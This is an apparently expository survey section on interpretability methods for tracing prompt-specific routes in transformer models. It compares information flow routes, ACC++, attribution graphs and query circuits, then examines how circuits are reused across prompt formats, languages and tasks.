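The indirect-object circuit contains 26 heads that matter on average over many sentences like the one about Mary and John. For any one of those sentences, some of the 26 may have done little, and heads outside the circuit may have helped. A route is meant to show which parts of the model carried out the computation for a single sentence, and most methods search for it in the unrolled graph.

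This leaves open what it means to carry a computation, and the four main extraction methods use different criteria. Information flow routes keep the largest contributions to the residual stream. ACC++ keeps the signals that make heads attend where they do. Attribution graphs keep the strongest effects inside a more interpretable copy of the model. Query circuits keep the edges that change the output when corrupted. These criteria can select different graphs for the same prompt.

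### Information flow routes: contributions to a sum

Ferrando and Voita trace a prediction backwards through a single forward pass, without a corrupted prompt. Every state of the residual stream is a sum of vectors, so at each state the algorithm only has to decide which vectors to follow:

1. Start from the final state of the stream at the last position.
2. Split it into the vectors that add up to it: the previous state at the same position, and whatever the attention block or MLP added.
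3. Score the importance of each vector and discard those below a threshold τ.
4. Move to the states that the remaining vectors came from and repeat, until only token embeddings remain.

If the attention weights from that run are treated as constants, the output of an attention block can be split further. Each head moves the vector A(i, j) · x(j) · OV from position j to position i, so each pair of a head and a source position gets its own score.

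A vector z is important to a sum y if it lies close to y:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

importance(z, y) = proximity(z, y) / (total proximity of all vectors in the sum)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Take y = (3, 1), the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1). The length of y is 4. The first vector is at a distance of 1 from y, so its proximity is 3, and the second is at a distance of 3, so its proximity is 1. Their importances are 0.75 and 0.25.

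The same y is also the sum of (4, 1) and (−1, 0). The first vector again has a proximity of 3. The second is at a distance of 5 from y, which exceeds the length of y, so the formula sets its proximity to 0 and the first vector gets all the importance. Yet without the second vector, the sum would have been (4, 1). A component that mainly cancels what others wrote can therefore drop out of the route, even though the prediction would have been different without it.

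Other suppressing components stay in the route but look like helpful ones. Suppose y = (3, 3) is the sum of (4, 1) and (−1, 2), and only the first entry affects the score of the right answer. The second vector lowers that score, but it gets an importance of 0.25 because it agrees with y in the second entry. Similarly, a route that includes a negative name mover would not show that the head lowers the score of "Mary".

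Importance also depends on how finely one divides the model. If two heads each write (1.5, 0) where one wrote (3, 0) before, each gets 0.375, so a threshold of 0.5 would keep the single head but discard both of the smaller ones. Ferrando and Voita note that MLPs generally score higher than heads because the method splits attention blocks into many vectors but leaves each MLP whole. They suggest separate thresholds for heads and MLPs but did not try them.

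To compare their results with the indirect-object circuit, Ferrando and Voita set τ to 0.03 and counted how often each head kept at least one edge. Subtracting the frequencies for prompts with three different names removed the generic heads that are not in the circuit. The previous-token heads, which are in the circuit, were also important for both kinds of prompt, so Ferrando and Voita conclude that these heads are not specific to the task. However, as with the "01" prompts in the greater-than task, a head can be equally active on both kinds of prompt and still write different outputs, so subtracting frequencies is not equivalent to patching.

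The method is much faster than ACDC, taking 5 seconds on 50 indirect-object examples compared with ACDC's 8 minutes. It also works on text for which nobody has designed a contrasting prompt. Ferrando and Voita ran it on 1,000 ordinary sentences in Llama 2 7B and found that the pattern of important components depended more on the current token's part of speech than on the next token's.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same but Different*, used route tracing alongside path patching to compare how models handle the past tense in English and Chinese. They added route tracing because Chinese verbs do not change with tense, which prevented them from building a matching pair of prompts. In their experience, the routes tended to be larger than circuits from patching and to contain more generic components.

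The method also takes attention patterns as given. The S-inhibition heads may appear in the route because they write into the stream at "to", but the route would not show that they work by changing the name movers' queries. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) criticizes the method's scores for having no signs and for covering only the values a head moves. It proposes UNPACK, which also uses one forward pass. UNPACK starts with each component's contribution to the right answer's score, then divides this credit among the earlier components that supplied the component's input, and so on back to the embeddings. The credit has a sign and can follow queries, keys and values separately.

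On GPT-2 small, UNPACK recovered the three connections between groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had described, including which input (queries, keys or values) each connection uses. It gave the most credit to the indirect object on 97 of 100 prompts. The first "John" kept strong credit while the second lost it, and this difference disappeared when the prompt had three different names. These results agree well with the known circuit, but some of the rules for dividing credit are conventions. For example, the variants that follow all three inputs give each a third of the credit, whatever the prompt.

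### ACC++: causes of an attention decision

ACC++ starts from the question that information flow routes leave out, which is why a head attended to a particular position. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed it from an earlier method by Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. Suppose a head attends from position d to position s. Singular value decomposition splits its QK matrix into pairs of directions, uₖ for the query side and vₖ for the key side, each pair with a strength σₖ. Leaving out the scaling by √d, the attention score before softmax is then

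score(d, s) = Σₖ [x(d) · uₖ] · σₖ · [vₖ · x(s)]

A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 such pairs. The stream x(d) is a sum of component outputs, so each combination of one earlier component and one direction adds its own amount to the score and is a candidate signal. For a head in layer 9, the query side has 118 possible sources (108 heads, nine MLPs and the embedding), which makes about 7,500 candidates.

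ACC++ uses integrated gradients, the averaging technique behind EAP-IG, to rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight. It removes them one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, recomputes the weight each time, and stops once the weight falls below a threshold τ. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the head to attend there. ACC++ then repeats the procedure for the key side.

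Suppose position s has a score of 4 and three other positions have 0, so s receives 95 per cent of the attention. Three candidates contribute 2.5, 1 and 0.5 to the score of 4. Removing the first leaves a score of 1.5 and 60 per cent of the attention. Also removing the second leaves 0.5 and 35 per cent, which is below a threshold of 50 per cent, so the trace would contain these two signals and not the third. A candidate that added 3 to all four scores would not appear either, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

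ACC++ traces a whole prediction by starting with the components that directly affect the logits of interest. It finds the signals behind each attention decision, then repeats the process for the heads that wrote those signals, until no attention decisions are left to explain.

The original method chose directions and components separately and replaced softmax with a linear approximation. Franco and colleagues report that treating them jointly and keeping the real softmax made the graphs much smaller:

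| Task and model | Nodes, original method | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, original method | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Indirect objects, Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |

Most signals used a single direction, and many have a recognisable meaning. Franco and colleagues collected the text on which each signal was strongest, then used language models to describe what the examples had in common and to judge whether the description fitted them better than random examples. For signals from 100 indirect-object prompts, the description passed a statistical test in 63 per cent of cases for GPT-2 small, 50 per cent for Pythia-160M and 31 per cent for Gemma-2 2B. Passing means only that the description beats chance. The pass rate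 was lowest for the largest model, which is discouraging for tracing much larger ones.

Removing the signals would make the head attend elsewhere, but this may matter little to the answer, for instance because another head does the same job. Franco and colleagues therefore also ablated signals in the running model. This often affected performance on indirect objects, even though it barely changed the direction or length of the stream. The trace also doesn't show what the heads move once they attend, or how an MLP produced the signal it wrote. So far, researchers have mainly used the trace to compare routes across prompt formats and languages, which the next section covers.

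### Attribution graphs: effects in a surrogate model

Heads and MLPs do many unrelated things, so an edge between two of them may not reveal much. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use features as nodes instead. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs with features that are each active on only a few tokens. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. They then substitute the transcoder for the MLPs to get a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, a replacement model with 10 million features had the same top prediction as the original on half of a set of test prompts.

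Since the other half did not match, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. It adds back the transcoder's error at every layer and position, and freezes the attention patterns and the scaling of the residual stream at their values in the original run. These changes guarantee that its output is exactly the same as the original model's, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

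With attention and scaling frozen, features affect one another linearly. If a(s) is the activation of feature s and w(s→t) the combined weight of all direct paths from s to a later feature t, the edge between them is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

and the edges into t add up to its input before the activation function. Unlike importance in an information flow route, an edge can be negative. The transcoder's errors enter the graph as error nodes, which have edges going out but none coming in. Any branch that leads back to an error node stops there.

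Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the edges' absolute values, or drop the negative ones, and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If A now stands for the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + ... = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers paths of two edges, A³ paths of three, and so on. Keeping the nodes with the most influence on the output typically reduces their number to a tenth while losing about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains.

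In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", one path handles the last digits and others the approximate size of the sum. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place and left the rest of the calculation unchanged. When they instead reversed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91. Adding 6 and 6 in the last place would have given 92, so the graph predicted the kind of error better than the exact result.

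Broader tests gave mixed results. The influence between pairs of features in the graph correlated well with the effect of ablating the earlier feature in the real model (a rank correlation of 0.72). Ameisen and colleagues also applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A long chain in an attribution graph is therefore less reliable than a single step.

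The tests on individual prompts are also more lenient than they may seem. They usually perturb whole groups of features and use whichever range of layers has the largest effect. Because they keep the attention patterns frozen, they cannot detect effects that a feature has by changing where a head attends.

For this reason, the graph sometimes misses the most interesting part of the computation. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. But it does not show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than to another word, which is the essential step in induction. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War has the same problem. It traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but does not show how the model determined that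 B was right.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added this missing step in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They train sparse autoencoders, which also split activations into features, on the residual stream at each layer. An attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from the query position and one from the key position, plus terms for biases and errors. Because each edge now spans only one layer, they can also calculate how much of it each head carried. However, effects through MLPs are no longer linear, so a graph may hold only for its own prompt.

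For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of a selected 3 to 10 per cent of the heads made the model predict generic aunts' names instead of repeating "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention of all other heads, the same change took fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that later heads otherwise compensated. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to tokens with features that mark an answer as correct, and steering these features supported that account.

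Explaining one attention score doesn't fully explain the attention pattern, because the attention each position receives also depends on the scores of the others. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the score of another word. Kamath and colleagues can inspect such negative contributions by hand but have no automatic way to find the important ones. ACC++ accounts for the other scores better because it recomputes the whole softmax, although its directions are often harder to interpret. Others have extended attribution graphs to attention by replacing the attention layers as well. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, offers graphs of this kind for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. They include attention nodes, each with a list of the features that determined where it attended.

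Attribution graphs have two other limitations. When Haiku refused an obfuscated request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to its origin. The graphs also show only active features by default, but sometimes a feature's inactivity matters. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. Finding these features required comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with a contrast prompt about an invented person.

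### Query circuits: effects on the output

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) apply the methods for finding dataset circuits to a single prompt. They write a corrupted version of the prompt that lacks the key information, score every edge with EAP-IG, and keep the highest-scoring edges. The nodes are whole heads and MLPs, not split by token position, so a query circuit is essentially a dataset circuit for one example.

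Scores from a single prompt are much noisier than scores averaged over many prompts. With 1,000 edges of GPT-2 small, query circuits for indirect objects recovered on average less than half of the model's performance on their own prompts, while one circuit for the whole dataset recovered about 65 per cent of the overall performance. Wu and Barez attribute this to noise in the gradients, which can give an irrelevant edge a high score on one prompt but tends to average out over many. They also point out that scoring edges separately does not account for how they act together.

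Measuring faithfulness is harder on one prompt, too. The usual ratio f divides the circuit's gain over the corrupted prompt by the model's gain. Over a well-chosen dataset the model's gain is large, but on a single prompt it may be tiny or even negative. Wu and Barez propose normalized deviation faithfulness instead:

NDF = 1 − min( |L(M, q) − L(C, q)| / |L(M, q) − L(M, q′)|, 1 )

Here L(M, q) is the model's performance on prompt q, L(C, q) is the circuit's, and q′ is the corrupted prompt. The formula is equivalent to 1 − |1 − f|, with negative values set to 0, so it penalises a circuit equally for doing better or worse than the model. Three marketing questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, illustrate the difference, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the model. Performance is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.

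| Question | Model, original prompt | Model, corrupted prompt | Circuit | f | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 1, the circuit ranks the right option highest and the model does not, so the old ratio rises above 2 and the new score falls to 0. Question 2 is stranger because the model does better on the corrupted prompt than on the original. An NDF of 0.68 means the gap between the circuit and the model is small compared with the effect of the corruption, but the corruption did not remove the behaviour being tested. NDF also remains sensitive to small gaps. If corrupting a prompt changed performance by only 0.02, a circuit that differed from the model by 0.02 would score 0.

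To find better circuits, Wu and Barez generate nine paraphrases of a question and compute edge scores for the original and each paraphrase. They build a circuit from each of the ten sets of scores, test them all on the original question, and keep the most faithful. On MMLU, this gave an average NDF of 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3 per cent of the model. Circuits built from the original question's scores alone needed 200,000 edges to reach the same average. Averaging the scores over all ten versions did no better than using the original's alone.

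The result shows that small faithful subgraphs exist for many questions, but choosing the best of ten by faithfulness makes a high score less impressive. Adding paraphrases can only raise the best score, even if the new candidates are no better on average. In the indirect-object task, the "paraphrases" were other prompts from the dataset, so the chosen circuit may not come from the prompt it is supposed to explain.

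Wu and Barez checked whether the winning circuits were due to chance by comparing ten 500-edge circuits for one sentence with the circuit for the dataset. All of them shared 66 edges, which suggests a common core but also a lot of variation. In another test, they ablated gender-related features in circuits for prompts on which GPT-2 small had a strong gender bias. Ablating them in the most faithful circuit reduced the bias by 0.063 on average, compared with 0.011 for the least faithful. The more faithful circuit was thus more useful for reducing bias, but most of the initial bias of 0.542 remained.

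### Contribution and causal effect

| Method | What makes an edge important | Needs a corrupted prompt | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | Its vector is a large part of the next sum | No | Suppression, and why heads attend where they do |
| ACC++ | Without its signal, a head would attend elsewhere | No | What heads move, and how MLPs compute |
| Attribution graphs | It has a strong effect in the surrogate model | No | Errors of the surrogate, inactive features and, in the original version, the causes of attention |
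| Query circuits | Corrupting it changes the output | Yes | Components that do the same work on both prompts |

A contribution describes what happened in one run, while a causal effect is the difference between that run and another in which something was changed. A vector can therefore have a large contribution and no causal effect. In the sum (3, 0) + (0, 1), the first vector has an importance of 0.75 and the second 0.25. If every later component reads only the second entry, removing the first vector changes nothing, and the second vector has all the effect. This can easily happen in a transformer, because each head reads only a small subspace of the stream.

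A contribution can also reach the output without affecting the choice between two answers. A head that adds 2 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John" leaves the logit difference unchanged. When a component is removed, another may also compensate for it, as the backup heads do for the name movers.

Conversely, a vector can have low importance and still affect the result. The vector (−1, 0) had an importance of 0, but removing it would change the sum. A small vector can have a large effect if it pushes a neuron past its threshold or determines which of two positions with nearly equal attention scores a head attends to.

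So a causal criterion seems preferable, but its result depends on the choice of replacement value. Measuring contributions requires no such choice, so it is a reasonable way to search for a route quickly, especially on text without a natural contrast. An intervention is still needed to support the claim that the prediction depended on the route.

### Testing a route against random edges

A simple check is to ablate or patch the edges in the route, measure how much the prediction changes, and repeat this with random sets of the same number of edges. If the route matters, intervening on it should harm the prediction more than intervening on the random sets. This comparison is necessary because disabling dozens of edges might harm the prediction wherever they are.

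Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, used this check on a very cheap way of finding routes. They score each attention edge as

s = A(i, j) · ‖V(j)‖

where A(i, j) is the attention weight and ‖V(j)‖ the length of the value vector at the source position. From the last token they keep the 15 highest-scoring incoming edges, then repeat this for the tokens that those edges came from, going back four steps in total. To ablate an edge, they set its attention weight to zero and rescale the remaining weights.

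On 100 induction prompts in GPT-2 small, the routes contained 71 edges on average. Ablating them lowered the logit of the correct token by 4.42, compared with 0.09 for random edges. On indirect-object prompts, ablating the routes lowered the logit difference by 5.30, compared with 0.13 for random edges. The effect was weaker in GPT-2 medium, where ablating the routes on induction prompts lowered the logit by only 1.51 on average. On 19 of those 100 prompts, it lowered the logit no more than ablating random edges did. According to Manvi and Tajreen, the trace sometimes follows a distracting edge with a high score, or stops before the end of a longer path.

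The comparison also exaggerates how well the tracing works. The method selects edges with high attention weights, while most random edges have very low ones, so ablating the route removes much more attention in total. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that this explains part of the gap and that they did not measure how much. A fairer control would ablate random edges with the same total attention, preferably at similar layers and positions. A stricter one would ablate the route traced for a different prompt of the same kind, which would also test whether the traced edges matter for this particular sentence.

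A route can outperform random edges and still be incomplete. For induction in GPT-2 small, the traces nearly always included the known heads 4.11, 5.5 and 5.8, but only sometimes included the known heads in later layers. Breaking one essential link is enough to damage the prediction, so a route that contains that link can pass the comparison with random edges even if much of the remaining mechanism is missing. Detecting such gaps requires a sufficiency test like the one Wu and Barez use for query circuits.

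## How different inputs and tasks reuse the same heads

GPT-2 small uses some of the same heads to repeat a sequence and to identify an indirect object, such as the person who received a drink. Induction heads are best known for copying, but in the indirect-object circuit, part of the induction mechanism helps to suppress a name.

### From copying to suppressing

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the induction heads match the second "John" to the first and attend to the word after the first, "went", as they would in any repeated sequence. Copying "went" would help if the text were repeating itself, but the next word here is "gave". The match is still informative because it shows that "John" appeared earlier.

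The duplicate-token heads detect the same repeat directly. The S-inhibition heads give the second "John" about half of their attention (0.51 on average). They bring the results from the induction heads and duplicate-token heads to the final "to" and steer the name movers away from "John", so the name movers copy "Mary". The name movers therefore do the final copying instead of the induction heads, and they copy a different word from the one the induction heads found.

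Wang and colleagues tested what the early heads pass on by patching in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads from sentences with an altered position signal. The logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8 per cent of that effect. The early heads therefore mostly pass on the position of the earlier mention rather than the name.

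An induction head usually raises the score of the token it attends to, but here the useful part of its output is a position. Wang and colleagues say that they did not investigate how the heads produce it. The stream at "went" contains information about both the word and its position, and the induction heads may copy both. Each S-inhibition head reads only a small subspace, so it could read the position and ignore the word. In that case the induction heads would be working as usual in this sentence, and only the way later heads use their output would be new. On repeated random tokens, two of the induction heads both matched and copied as the usual definition requires, so at least these two are ordinary induction heads.

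### Prompt formats

If later heads can use the same output in different ways, a list of heads doesn't determine how a model handles a given prompt. Franco and colleagues studied this with ACC++, their method for tracing the signals that make heads attend where they do. They traced indirect-object prompts with 15 wordings and two name orders. The indirect object comes first in the ABBA order ("Mary and John ... John") and second in the BABA order ("John and Mary ... John").

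They treated each route as a set of edges, each paired with the direction that its signal uses, and defined the distance between two routes as

distance(R₁, R₂) = 1 − |R₁ ∩ R₂| / |R₁ ∪ R₂|

The distance between two routes is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Two routes through the same heads can be far apart if the signals between those heads differ. A clustering algorithm then grouped the routes by distance.

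In GPT-2 small, the routes split cleanly by name order into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, with no clear grouping by wording inside either. In Pythia-160M, they formed more clusters, which were small and followed the wording. Both models solve the task, so which prompts count as the same kind depends on the model as well as the task. A researcher who balanced the name orders but used a single wording would miss most of the variation in Pythia.

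To find out what separates the two clusters in GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues chose the most typical route from each and compared the signals that every head received. Many were similar, but the signals reaching name mover 9.9 at the final "to" pointed in opposing directions in the two orders (their cosine similarity was negative).

In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal automatically labelled as the second item in a parallel pair. S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the same signal at "to", so head 9.9's query there matches its key at "Kelly", and the head attends to "Kelly". This is a slightly different picture of inhibition, in which the signal draws the head towards "Kelly" and, because attention weights sum to one, away from "Jack". When the names are in the other order, the indirect object is the first of the pair,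 so this cue is not available. The signals in that case have vaguer labels, such as tokens in parallel structures that repeat an earlier element.

The clusters are better supported than their labels, which a language model generated and Franco and colleagues call suggestive. But the difference fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the position of the repeated name matters more than its identity, since changing the name order changes the positions. Patching head 9.9's input signals from one name order into the other would be a good test of whether those signals have different functions.

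### A circuit that works when its algorithm should fail

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues attributed to their circuit discards repeated names and outputs the one that remains. It has no answer when both names occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested such prompts by inserting "Mary was happy" before the last clause, and then made it worse with another sentence about Mary. Wang and colleagues had tried similar insertions on the full model, but not on the circuit alone. These are the logit differences between "Mary" and "John" on 200 prompts of each kind:

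| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | none added |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model does worse with each extra "Mary", as expected if it relies on detecting repeats. The original circuit is meant to explain the model, but its score hardly drops, and on the last set it is more than twice as high as the full model's.

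Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers run a circuit on its own. In the original circuit, only the second "John" feeds the heads that detect repeats. The test replaces the input those heads would receive from other positions, including the second "Mary", with averages. The S-inhibition heads then receive information about only one repeated name, which is always the wrong answer. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it gives the second "John" more than twice as much. Nainani and colleagues call the effect S2 hacking, after the usual label for the subject's second mention.

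The researchers specified which token position can carry the signal that a name is repeated, and this choice builds the name to avoid into the circuit. The circuit's high score is therefore not evidence that GPT-2 small handles the new prompts in the same way. Any circuit with fixed token positions could have this problem when the positions encode the answer.

A new search on the altered prompts gives better evidence of reuse. Path patching again picked out the same name movers and S-inhibition heads, and no new head had a substantial direct effect on the output. The circuit kept its original 26 heads and 110 edges, and gained 10 edges from the second "Mary" and another 10 from the third. The added edges carry a signal to suppress the right answer, which lowers the logit difference and brings the circuit closer to the model. With them, the circuit accounts for 77 per cent of the model's logit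 difference on the first variant and 79 per cent on the second, compared with 90 per cent on the original prompts.

The complete overlap in heads is slightly weaker evidence of reuse than it seems, because the new circuits started from the old one and the search mostly added connections. The new circuits could be missing heads with small effects. It is also not fully clear how the model chooses between two repeated names. In the full model, S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mainly to the second "John", which helps it choose. Both the model and the new circuit do better when "Mary" is the first name in the prompt, and previous-token head 2.2 attends much more to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues think the choice may begin with this head, but leave closer study to later work.

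### Languages

Translating a prompt changes nearly all of its tokens but may leave the task the same. Zhang and colleagues traced information flow routes for 50 English and 50 Chinese indirect-object prompts in BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, and counted how often each head was important. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the English prompts with English prompts for an unrelated task, forming the past tense, and the correlation was still 0.48. Many of the heads important for both tasks were also important for the Chinese prompts. They suspect that such heads matter for a wide range of tasks, but did not test this. Much of the 0.72 correlation may therefore be unrelated to indirect objects. The evidence for a shared mechanism is the difference between the two correlations, along with further tests in which the main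 heads performed the same functions in both languages.

Separately trained models can contain the same motifs. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with a Chinese model of the same architecture and found largely the same groups of heads in the same arrangement. In place of negative name movers, the Chinese model had a copy-suppression head that reads directly from the duplicate-token heads and lowers the score of the repeated name.

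A task can also differ between languages in only one step. Forming the past tense, for example, requires changing the verb in English but not in Chinese. In Qwen2-0.5B, Zhang and colleagues found a few heads in layer 21 that promote the right verb in both languages. Another head, 19.4, promotes past-tense words and was often active only in English. Ablating the MLPs of the last few layers reduced the share of prompts with the correct top prediction from 58 to 18 per cent in English, but only from 25 to 24 per cent in Chinese. The model seems to use the same components to select the verb in both languages, and additional ones to inflect it in English.

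Shared heads may still exchange different signals. In four versions of the indirect-object task (English, Spanish, French and Portuguese), Franco and colleagues found that the multilingual model mGPT used common components across languages. But when they clustered the routes by signal, the routes split first by name order and then, within each order, by language. Spanish and Portuguese mixed more than the others. The average distance between two languages' routes also correlated with linguistic measures of how different the languages are:

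| Model | Correlation with syntactic distance | Correlation with genetic distance |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Genetic distance here means distance in the family tree of languages. The correlations are high but rest on six pairs, which are not independent because they come from only four languages. The four names can be assigned to the four sets of routes in only 24 ways, so even the best possible match would have at least a 1 in 24 chance of arising by accident. Three of the languages are Romance, so much of the correlation could come from English being different from the other three. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive. Adding languages such as German and Dutch would show whether the distances follow language families or only separate English from the rest.

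### Tasks

Unlike changes to name order, extra sentences or translation, the second task in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) changes the question. In this task, Colored Objects, the prompt lists, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. A solved example comes first to show that the answer should be a colour. GPT-2 small performs poorly on this task, so Merullo et al. used GPT-2 medium, after confirming by path patching that it has an indirect-object circuit much like the one in the smaller model.

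In both tasks, the prompt repeats a word, which the model uses to choose which of several earlier words to copy. It avoids copying the repeated name in one task and uses the repeated "pencil" to pick a colour in the other. At the second "pencil", duplicate-token and induction heads find the first one. Three "content gatherer" heads then carry information about the question to the last position, where mover heads use it to choose a colour. Preventing the last position from attending to the question's key words through these three heads cut accuracy from 49.6 to 35 per cent, close to guessing among three colours. Accuracy was 49.9 per cent when the same intervention was applied to three random heads from those layers.

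Merullo and colleagues selected the 2 per cent most important heads at each stage of patching. This gave 32 heads across the two circuits, of which 25 (78 per cent) were in both. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover were only in the indirect-object circuit, and the content gatherers were only in the other. By contrast, Merullo and colleagues say the greater-than circuit has essentially no overlap with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. That is nearly right, since those two circuits share only two of their 31 heads, both of them induction heads.

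The model nearly always narrowed the answer to the three listed colours and then chose badly. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all three colours, so their signal didn't favour any of them. Merullo and colleagues repaired this by hand, forcing the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours:

| Heads with corrected attention | Accuracy |
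|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

With the repair, the inhibition heads reduced the movers' attention to the wrong colours by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the movers' contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The inhibition heads' direct effect on the output was too small to explain the gain in accuracy. So the connection from inhibition heads to movers, which researchers had described only for names, also works for colours when it gets a suitable signal. This is stronger evidence of a reusable mechanism than the 78 per cent figure. The repair doesn't give the model a way to solve the task, because whoever points the heads at the wrong colours must already know the right one. The negative mover's effect is unsurprising, because that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

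Part of the 78 per cent overlap may arise because the answers in both tasks, names and colours, are single words copied from the prompt. Any two tasks of this form might share mover heads, even if the model used unrelated methods to choose the word. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its own comparison, where both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the shared heads could be combining evidence in the same way or merely producing the same kind of answer.

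Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied more closely related tasks. They trained a small encoder–decoder model on ten ways of editing a string, such as copying it, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. For each operation, they learned a mask over the model's individual activations. The resulting circuits kept between 13 and 39 per cent of the activations, far more than the circuits in the previous examples.

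They measured overlap as the number of shared activations divided by the number in either circuit. Most pairs scored between 0.20 and 0.30, while the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting scored 0.36 to 0.42 with one another. The size of the circuits matters for reading these figures. Two random sets that each contain a fraction p and q of all activations have an expected overlap of about

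pq / (p + q − pq)

For reversing and swapping, with 16 per cent each, the value expected by chance is 0.09, well below the observed 0.42. Copying and prepending, a much less similar pair, also scored above chance, at 0.18 against an expected 0.11. Some activations may be useful for nearly every operation in this model.

The circuit for repeating a string could also copy one with 90 per cent accuracy, but the circuit for copying could not repeat a string at all. This makes sense if repeating includes copying and needs something more. The overlap between two circuits did not reliably predict whether one could do the other's task. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting shared many activations, but the reversing circuit scored 1 per cent on swapping and 0 per cent on shifting.

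Mondorf and colleagues also merged pairs of circuits. On the "echo" operation, which repeats only the last symbol, the repeating circuit had an accuracy of 6 per cent and the reversing circuit 0, but their union reached 78 per cent. Merging also reduced accuracy at reversing strings from 96 to 10 per cent. If the circuits were separate modules, combining them might produce a new skill, but it should not have damaged reversal so badly. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the merger may shift activations towards a task that the full model already knows. They claim only some degree of modularity, in one small model trained on one artificial dataset.

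### Shared algorithm or shared machinery

These comparisons all look for overlap between tasks that someone already suspected were related. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, object that two tasks may share a component because every task needs it. They cite Merullo and colleagues and Mondorf and colleagues as examples of work that does not distinguish this possibility from a shared algorithm. Distinguishing them requires knowing how circuits for unrelated tasks overlap.

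Li and Subramani used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. They ran these on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored the model's nodes and took the top 10 per cent as that prompt's circuit, Cᵢ. They then built a consensus circuit from the nodes that occur in at least a share P of these:

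S(P) = { c : (number of prompts with c in Cᵢ) / n ≥ P }

where n is the number of prompts. To measure consistency, they asked how much of a typical prompt's circuit the consensus covers:

Reuse@P = (1/n) Σᵢ |S(P) ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Suppose three prompts have the circuits {A, B}, {A, B} and {A, C}. With P at 50 per cent, the consensus is {A, B}. It covers all of the first two circuits and half of the third, so reuse is 0.83. With P at 100 per cent, only A remains and reuse falls to 0.5.

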